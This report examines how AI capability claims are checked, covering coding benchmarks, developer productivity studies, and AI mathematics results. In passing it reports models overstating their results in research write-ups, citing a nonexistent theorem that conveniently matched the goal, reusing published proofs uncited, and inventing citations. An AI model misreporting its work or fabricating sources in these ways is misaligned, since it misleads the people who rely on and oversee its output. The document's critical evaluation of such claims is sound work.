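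METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches for three Python projects. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. The automated tests had passed 265 of the patches and failed 31. The maintainers could accept a patch or request changes, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI system had written it.

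Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste. To measure this, METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model whose patches were accepted on 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the models' scores from the automated tests were 24.2 points higher than their adjusted scores from the maintainers, and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted ones. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while the maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

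METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate. That rate is based on only 47 patches, so its standard error is almost 7 points, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The gap would then be about 16 to 30 points, which is large even at the low end.

METR also assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that had failed the tests, and used the 31 failed patches to check this. Those patches covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers would have accepted a patch on only one of them. With so few tasks, the true share could be as high as 19%, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

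The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. The table shows how much faster test scores rose per year than maintainers' scores, with standard errors in brackets:

| Patches included | Gap (points) | Difference in yearly progress (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led the field when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Only the scikit-learn project | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
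| Only the Sphinx project | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

The gap is similar in every row, but the difference in progress ranges from clearly positive to negative. METR calls this part of its evidence weak.

Some of the rejected patches failed only on style, while others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the bug. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a review. METR also expects better prompts to solve many of the problems. The conditions weren't entirely realistic either. The maintainers lacked their usual automated checks, which made reviewing harder, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The study does establish that a score of 60% on this benchmark doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of a project's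 bug reports unaided.

Expert judgement also works outside programming. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which reviewers consider the agent's result at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The other three models with scores in the same table ranged from 17.9% to 21.3%.

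This index includes a human baseline, because a professional also did each project, but it doesn't measure the client's time. By the formula above, at a rate of 41.3%, clients who would otherwise do the work themselves save time only if instructing the agent and checking its result takes less than about two fifths as long as doing the job. That is easy with a logo, which the client can judge at a glance, but may be hard with a set of accounts.

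### Following people as they adopt AI

Researchers can test whether AI changes how much people get done by comparing their output before and after they start using it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

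Some of this increase may not come from AI, since the target itself might have changed how people worked. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then divided that change by the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same in those months. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, a factor of 1.5, while these coworkers go from 20 to 24, a factor of 1.2. The estimated effect of AI is then a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25.

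Their main estimate is that using AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The method excludes anything that affected all developers at once, including any benefit from automatic code review. They therefore put the full effect of AI between about 1.5 and 2.09, depending on how much of the company-wide increase was due to AI.

The true effect could also be smaller. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, but developers with more code to write will also use AI more.

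The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features increased more than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes later, although this doesn't rule out code that is merely hard to maintain.

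Much of the extra work fell on reviewers. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The company paid for AI without limits and had many new projects, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

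A merged change is still not a product that anyone uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Using developers from the same year would have been risky, because many people use AI without leaving a public trace. These are the estimated effects of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

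| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, the usual measure of coding activity, therefore rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks. Each stage needs the output of the stage before it and also human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to release. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and the human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

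[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on its input, as opposed to human effort, and σ measures how easily the two can replace each other. The estimates fit a σ of 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ were one half, 2.8 times as much input would give only 1.24 times as much output, and even unlimited input would give only 1.26 times. For example, a team with time to review and release ten features a month gains little from a hundred drafts.

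Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four large marketplaces. Since mid-2025, the number has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, hasn't risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which. The counts also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

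Developers might adopt a tool just when they begin a large project, and this study's estimate of AI's effect would then include the extra work. To limit this error, Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity in the previous 12 weeks and, as a check, ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Matching can't remove the error completely, because developers' past activity doesn't show what they plan to do next.

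### Deciding by chance who uses AI

A randomised trial removes this problem because chance decides who uses AI or when. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they already worked on, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, with equal odds. When allowed AI, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and many recorded their screens.

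Defining the tasks beforehand matters because AI can lead people to write longer code or split their work into more pieces. A count of lines or pull requests would then rise even if nobody got more done. This trial instead measured how long a fixed task took, including any corrections after review.

The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the slowdown is very uncertain. The raw difference was 34%, which Becker and colleagues adjusted because the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, going by the developers' own forecasts.

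Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They predicted quite well which tasks would take longest, so they weren't careless judges of time in general. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

These results weaken claims of usefulness that rest on users' own reports. MIT Sloan reports that Demirer hears of developers finishing in minutes what used to take a day. Such accounts may be accurate for the coding itself, but people may forget the time they spend on prompts and corrections. METR (2026) still uses surveys as a cheap supplement to other evidence, and asks about speed and value separately. The two can differ if AI leads people to do work they would otherwise have skipped, as with the Bun port.

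The setting helps explain the slowdown. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often had to clean up those they accepted. Becker and colleagues stress that the result doesn't show AI is useless elsewhere, for instance in small new projects or unfamiliar code.

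METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, but developers had become reluctant to work without AI. The trial covered over 800 tasks and had 57 developers, including ten from the first trial. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time AI saved.

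Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others. AI would save 5 hours out of 20, or 25%. If the developer submits only the five tasks on which AI makes no difference, the trial will find no saving, however carefully the tasks are assigned.

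METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the selection problem worse. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI, and others couldn't say how long a task had taken because they did other work while an agent was running. The first trial may have had a milder form of the selection problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

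There are other ways to run such a trial, each with a drawback. Researchers can give everyone the same set tasks, but these may not resemble the developers' normal work. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to take part, but would cost more. Researchers can also randomly assign each person, instead of each task, to work with or without AI. Participants then can't hold back particular tasks, but people who dislike working without AI are even less likely to join, and the trial needs more participants to detect the same effect.

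Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Both groups worked on the same set of laboratory tasks for eight weeks. The researchers had preregistered the trial, the assessors didn't know who had used AI, and anyone who dropped out counted as not finishing. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only nine people finished in total, so the trial can't rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by more than half.

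### How can AI slow developers down and double their output?

The programming studies can all be right because they measured different things at different times. METR's first trial found the 19% slowdown in early 2025, on large, old projects. A study by He and colleagues also found little benefit in old code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. That study runs until April 2026, by which time agents were much better than the tools in METR's first trial.

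A developer can also take longer on each task and still finish more tasks. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand, but two and a half hours when the developer supervises two agents working on separate tasks at once. The developer then finishes two tasks in two and a half hours instead of four. METR's first trial, which measured time per task, would have recorded a slowdown, while the number of pull requests completed per hour would have risen by 60%.

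Finally, more pull requests don't necessarily mean more releases. Demirer and colleagues found a 2.5-fold increase in pull requests, larger than the doubling at the company, but the increase in public releases was much smaller. In the company study, He and colleagues didn't measure how much customers gained from the extra code. Employers need that figure to know whether AI pays for itself, and no study here provides it.

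### Hurricane forecasts

In some kinds of work, AI predictions can soon be checked against what happened. The US National Hurricane Center issues official forecasts of where each storm will go and how strong it will be. In 2025 it began working with an AI model from Google DeepMind, which has done well at predicting storms' paths. Once a storm has passed, both the model's forecasts and the official ones can be scored against its actual path and strength.

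This design avoids several problems that affect benchmarks. The model can't have seen the answers in training, because the storm hasn't happened yet. The questions are the ones forecasters face in their work. Both sides forecast the same storms, so neither gets an easier set. But a season contains few storms, and errors in successive forecasts of the same storm tend to be related, so a small lead for either side could be due to chance.

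The official forecasters can consult DeepMind's model, so the scores compare the model alone with people who can use it, rather than forecasting with and without AI. If the forecasters already follow the model closely, their forecasts may have improved a lot, and the gap between the two scores will understate how useful the model is. Measuring that improvement would require a second group of experienced forecasters to predict the same storms without the model.

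## How is a claim that AI has discovered something new checked?

A hurricane forecast turns out right or wrong within days. A discovery is harder to check, because someone who announces that an AI system has discovered something is usually making four statements at once. Each needs its own evidence:

| Statement | Evidence for it | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The result is correct | Experts or a proof-checking program accept the proof | The proof contains a sign error |
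| It is new | A search finds no earlier version | An old paper has the same answer |
| The AI system produced it | A record of every prompt and all human help | A mathematician supplied the main idea |
| The system has a general ability | Its success rate on problems chosen beforehand | One success hides thousands of failures |

Mathematics shows the differences best, because a computer can mostly settle whether a result is correct. But *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that even in mathematics, a checked proof establishes only a formal result, and that separate evidence is needed to show whether the result is new, whether it is significant and what humans contributed.

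The largest test case is a set of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which OpenAI published on October 6, 2026, with solutions to or partial progress on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to release them.

### What a proof checker establishes

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already checked. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and nobody has to follow the argument.

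However, Lean only checks that the proof establishes the statement in the code. A person still has to confirm that this is the statement in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless translation replaces "positive whole numbers" with "natural numbers", which include 0 in Lean. The translated statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

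A mistake that makes a statement false would do little harm, because Lean would reject every attempt to prove it. It is more dangerous to make the statement too easy to prove. For example, any claim about all even primes greater than 2 is true, whatever the claim is, because there are no such primes. Lean would accept the proof, and only someone who read the statement carefully would notice that it applied to no numbers.

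This reading is harder for some theorems than for others. One of OpenAI's papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Lean statement of this theorem leaves little room for a mistake. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard library, which human experts have checked.

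At the other extreme, the company Axiom had its AI system prove in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups on the list. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, because a wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. This reasoning doesn't rule out a list that includes too much.

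Someone also has to run the code. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena describes running out of memory when trying to check it. The check succeeded on a machine lent by Anthropic, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The checking program, Lean, can also contain errors. Its developers found one in 2026 that could have let a false proof through, and there may be others. Such errors are a much smaller risk than a mistake in the statement being proved, but they are a reason to have outsiders repeat the check, as one did for the zeta result.

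About 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, and Xena suspects that OpenAI published before some of the code was finished. For many of the other papers, nobody had systematically compared the theorem in the paper with the one in the code by mid-November. Xena sees no reason to expect mismatches in those papers.

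Readers have to find the mistakes in papers that have no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues count another 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics. These numbers aren't an error rate, because nobody could have read 722 papers carefully in a few days.

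Errors can also spread when papers depend on each other. One of the manuscripts, which is 62 pages long, shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release. If either of those fails, this proof fails too, however carefully people have read the manuscript itself.

### Why the number of attempts matters

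OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The 372 problems with results are about 9% of those. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems tried.

Judging a model's ability from the problems it solved requires knowing how many it attempted, although that number doesn't affect whether any one proof is correct. A model that solves ten problems out of 12 is likely to solve the next one, while a model that solves ten out of 4,000 almost certainly isn't, though the two announcements could look the same. When OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in August 2026, it said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If the model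 had solved one problem in ten, the cost per solution, including failed attempts, would have been up to $20,000.

Failed attempts also need to be counted in the cost of the October release's results. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. The model tried about 11 problems for each one with a result, so if failures cost as much as successes, the total was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. That would still be cheap compared with a mathematician's salary.

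Many attempts also give errors more chances to get through. If reviewers wrongly accepted 1% of failed attempts, they would accept about one false solution from 100 failures, but about 36 from 3,600, a tenth of the number of solutions OpenAI published. Even a small reviewer error rate is therefore a serious problem when a system tries thousands of problems, and computer-checked proofs help most in such cases.

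The success rate also depends on who chose the problems. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) took one conjecture from each of 200 randomly chosen recent mathematics papers. They gave each conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol, then gave the unsolved ones to a stronger version of that model, and those still unsolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed these and accepted 84%, or about 105 of the 200 conjectures. The median attempt cost less than $2.

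No experts checked the answers, and a copy of the model may overlook the same errors as the original. Some of the counterexamples also refuted only the wording of a conjecture. One used the trivial group, which has a single element, and another used a graph with a single point. Whoever posed the conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases. These counterexamples can be correct and new but teach a mathematician only to write more carefully. About 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two rounds were standard examples that any specialist would try.

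Results were very different on a harder selection of problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a list of them online. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark of 68 problems that Bloom picked from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. The AI system has $300 per problem, works without human guidance and must give its answer in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other AI systems solved none. By the rule for repeated failures, a system that fails at all 68 could still have a success rate of about 4%, so Astra's lead may be luck.

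| Problems | Who tried them | Share solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 4,000 open problems | OpenAI's unreleased model | 9%, including partial results |
| 200 random conjectures from recent papers | Three GPT models in turn | About 53%, reviewed only by a model |
| 68 Erdős problems chosen for interest and difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | 3%, checked in Lean |

The table can't be used to rank the systems, because their models, budgets and standards of proof differ. But much of the variation in results probably comes from differences between the problems. One person may have spent only a few weeks on a conjecture from a recent paper, while many mathematicians may have tried to solve a well-known Erdős problem. A claim that AI can solve "open problems" therefore means little unless it specifies the problems.

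### Is the result new?

In a well-known case from October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil wrongly announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems from Bloom's list. Bloom replied that "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published. The search was useful, since even Bloom had missed them, but it didn't produce new mathematics.

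The episode suggests that the more people have been looking for a result, the safer it generally is to call it new. Before October 2026, nobody had been able to exclude zeros of the zeta function from a strip of any fixed width. An earlier proof would have been famous, so number theorists could be confident that this one was new without searching any training data. For a problem that few people follow, even a careful search can miss an old solution in another language or under another name.

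A new result can still rest on old ideas. The zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, and Leech and colleagues quote a commentator who saw "nothing much" original in it. Adamczewski and Bloom borrow a spectrum from the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, the model repeats a solution from its training data. Towards the other end, it combines known techniques in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. Most disputes about novelty concern results in between, where experts can disagree.

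In 2022, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaTensor had found ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications than before. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) presents this as a claim of novelty that was later refuted, because Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer showed that standard search methods could find some of the same algorithms.

A result is new if nobody had found it before, even if somebody could have. For example, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications used to multiply two 5×5 matrices from 98 to 96, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. Kauers and Moosbauer soon reduced it to 95. Their success shows that finding such algorithms doesn't take an AI system and that AlphaTensor's answer wasn't the best possible, but it doesn't show that anyone had a method with 96 multiplications before AlphaTensor did.

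GNoME, another DeepMind system, has drawn more fundamental criticism. In 2023 its developers announced 2.2 million new crystal structures, which they compared to 800 years of knowledge. According to Mossel, experts later showed that a significant portion were chemically unstable or trivial variations of known compounds. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, whose 2024 critique Mossel cites, found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at the same time.

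When an AI system is said to have discovered new materials, both correctness and novelty are in doubt. If a predicted structure is unstable, the prediction is wrong, and a compound that differs from a known one only by a slight disorder in its composition is hardly a discovery. GNoME's developers reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of its structures. This is good evidence that GNoME can predict real materials, but it does little to show that GNoME discovered them, since those laboratories made them without its help. A fair test would be to try to synthesize a random sample of the remaining structures.

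### Did the AI system find it, and could it do so again?

For the October release, the evidence about how much humans contributed comes mostly from OpenAI. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports the company's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, along with a summary of the model's attempts at each. The zeta result did not follow the usual procedure and probably took far more computing. Nothing suggests that mathematicians secretly supplied the ideas, but outsiders can't rule this out from a finished proof.

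First Proof, a project by academic mathematicians, was designed to answer this question. *First Proof* (2026) explains that the project uses problems from mathematicians' own research that they have solved but not yet posted online. No model can have memorised the solutions, and the organisers know that they exist.

In the first round, in February 2026, anyone could try the ten problems for a week. The organisers didn't supervise the attempts or grade the answers, so this round has no official score. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, describes the results as mixed, with the companies' internal efforts doing far better than their public models. Nobody could verify how much the companies' employees had helped.

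The organisers therefore ran the second round themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Four systems had up to 24 hours for ten new problems, without human interaction. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro worked from a single prompt, and three university teams supplied harnesses that called public models many times. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, and two or three expert referees judged each of the 39 solutions as they would a journal submission. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions.

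Between them, the systems passed on seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed on six and lost a possible seventh to a server fault. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own passed on five.

The problems' contributors had estimated beforehand how difficult their problems were, and most said how long they had taken. Their effort turned out to be a poor guide to what the systems could do:

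| Problem | The contributors' effort | Systems that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of their working time | 0 of 4 |
| Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to the lattice problem cost $11. The two mathematicians spent months, but that time included work on a larger conjecture, so the comparison overstates the model's advantage. Still, it shows that neither the length of a human proof nor the time it took reliably indicates how hard a problem is for an AI system.

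Similarity to published work was a better guide. One problem asked for the limiting proportions of a certain kind of paper Möbius band, and its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had published a proof of a related result. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting that proof. Two of them reused Schwartz's terms or labels without citing the paper, which the organisers said they would have treated as plagiarism in a person's work. Keeping solutions off the internet therefore prevents a model from recalling the answer, but not from adapting a published proof of a related result. In other cases the systems took their own approaches. For the stochastic equations, ProofCouncil gave a new argument and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the contributors had.

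Some wrong answers were hard to recognise. On the geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that does not appear in the paper it credited. The supposed theorem matched exactly what the model had to prove, and the rest was then easy. On the stochastic equations, it misquoted a known result at the most difficult step, and the referees thought a non-expert would easily miss the error.

First Proof (2026) reports a third round, held in October with ten more problems. ProofCouncil solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra, used on its own, solved seven. Astra's answers cost $36 in total, compared with $117 for its predecessor's in June. A system based on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, solved none, although its attempts cost about $2,000. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

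With ten problems a round, luck still matters. Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 35% to 93%, and the problems changed between rounds, so two extra successes alone are weak evidence of progress. The rounds are also narrow, because the organisers chose questions with short proofs (up to eight pages in June and 12 in October) and people had already found the right question to ask. The June problems were harder than a random sample of such questions, because several public models had failed to solve them in a preliminary screening test.

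Within those limits, First Proof provides the details that most announcements leave out. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) presents the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template with blanks for the tools, expense, human supervision, tasks, fields, success rate and quality of the results. For GPT-6 Astra in October, the entries would be $36, no human input, ten unpublished problems from different fields, and seven correct solutions, often with poor citations. Tao calls the project an independent assessment, but also helped build one of the harnesses in the second round. First Proof accepts donations from Anthropic and OpenAI but runs the tests itself and publishes its logs and referee reports.

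The same approach works outside mathematics, but it is harder to keep the answer secret. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

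Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores don't measure how well they would have invented it. They still didn't fully solve the task, which suggests that making a known method work is itself difficult. The test also involves only one method. A model that fails to reinvent it might have found a different one, so a low score on one task is weak evidence of how the model would do on another.

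Unpublished questions, like those in First Proof, avoid that problem. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two such questions about AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Because there were only two attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 78%. The researchers were well placed to judge the work, but they might have preferred answers like their own. First Proof reduces that risk by using outside referees.

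### Can anyone refute a claim of discovery?

Mossel doubts that claims of AI discovery are scientific. The philosopher Karl Popper held that some possible evidence must be able to prove a scientific statement wrong. Mossel argues that outsiders can't refute claims about what language models have discovered by reasoning, because the companies keep the training data secret, keep changing the models, don't publish the conversations that led to the discovery, and don't report the failures.

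Checking a proof doesn't require the model's training data, and neither does refuting a claim of novelty, since one older paper containing the result is enough. Bloom refuted OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems without seeing any of GPT-5's training data. The training data are secret, however, and Mossel points out that a model could have read a result in another language or in different words, where even a good search might miss it.

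The training data matter more for the claim that the model reasoned its way to the result, because a model that has read the answer could present it as its own. First Proof answers this objection by using new problems, but only while they stay private, so its organisers asked contributors not to discuss them with AI systems unless the provider kept no record. The objection still partly applies to the Möbius band problem, because nobody can list every related proof that a model has read.

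Companies change their models, which can make it impossible to repeat a run. This hardly matters for a single discovery, because a reader can still check the proof years later. It is an obstacle for a claim about a general ability, because a failed replication may only reflect an update. Companies could solve this by keeping old versions available. Models that anyone can download don't have this problem, but the one system in the October round of First Proof that was built on such a model solved none of the problems.

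A stronger objection is that the conversations are missing. A correct proof doesn't show who had the main idea, and testing on new problems doesn't help if an expert guides the model through them. Even a complete transcript might leave out earlier conversations that the system had summarised and stored, so Mossel asks for all of them. First Proof solves the problem by sending the prompts itself, but for most of OpenAI's 372 problems, readers have to accept the company's description.

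Companies also often leave out failures. Mossel's main example is a 2025 study in which Google DeepMind and Tao applied an AI agent called AlphaEvolve to 67 research problems. Mossel praises the choice of problems and the limited time, but criticizes the study for omitting the full history of prompts and failures and the total computing cost. OpenAI's figure of 4,000 problems shows that a company can disclose how many it tried. A benchmark such as *FrontierMath Erdős* provides more information, because the problems and budget are fixed beforehand and everyone can see which problems the system failed to solve.

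So Mossel's reasons don't support a conclusion as broad as the paper's. People can refute claims that a result is correct or new, and have refuted some within days. But the objections about transcripts and failures count against claims that an AI system worked alone or has a general ability, unless somebody outside the company has run the test. Mossel also cites *GSM-Symbolic* as strong evidence that models retrieve answers instead of reasoning, but later analyses have weakened that evidence considerably.

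Mossel's remedy is also too broad. A discovery would count as scientifically valid only if the public had the training code, a searchable copy of all the training data, the model's weights and the full transcript. Few commercial models could meet that standard, and it would exclude even a proof that Lean has checked and every expert accepts. Mathematicians don't have to list everything they have read for their peers to accept a proof. A company would give up much less by publishing a transcript and a count of failures, and these would address the most important objections.

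Mossel also points out that neither of these would show how much the AI system contributed. Measuring that requires knowing what the same researchers could have achieved with the same resources but without the system. For a problem that has been open for decades, mathematicians' failed attempts without AI provide a rough baseline. A conjecture published last month has no such record, and its author might soon have proved it without AI.

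## How long does a finding about AI stay true?

A finding about what AI models do may stop being true because companies keep replacing the models. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. Queen and Zou have since repeated the test with newer models and report that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely invent a work. Because the two studies tested different models, the new result isn't a failed replication, and nothing suggests that Walters and Wilder miscounted.

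The surest way to tell an outdated finding from a mistaken one is to repeat the test on the original model. If that model still shows the effect, the finding was right and newer models behave differently. If it doesn't show the effect under the same conditions, the finding was probably wrong. For example, Apple had tested GPT-4o for *GSM-Symbolic*, so when GPT-4o's score recovered in the retest, that pointed to a fault in the problems.

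### Fifty findings, twenty models

Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models. Their 20 models came from eight developers, who had released them between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, Queen and Zou ran the same experiment on these models and fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with release date. These are their verdicts as of September 30, 2026:

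| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expired | 22 | Models miscount letters, miss facts in the middle of long texts, or drop a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | Models invent software packages, give in to jailbreaks, or prefer longer answers when they act as judges |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | Models favour their own answers as judges, praise what the user likes, and pick "random" numbers unevenly |

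Each verdict depends on the relative effect size, which is the effect on the trend line divided by the effect in the original paper. A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as before, and a finding expires when the value falls to 0.2 or less. In an invented example, the trend line for made-up citations falls evenly from 33% for models released in July 2024 to 6% for models released in September 2026. Compared with the original 55%, the latest relative effect size is 6/55, or about 0.11. The finding expired in about April 2026, when the line crossed 11%, a fifth of the original figure.

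An expired finding can describe a problem that still matters. In this example, a review with 50 references would still contain about three invented ones. One model on the panel might invent 30% of its references without changing the verdict, as long as the trend line stays low. Queen and Zou acknowledge that a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some models. Someone who uses a small, cheap model should therefore test that model rather than rely on the verdict.

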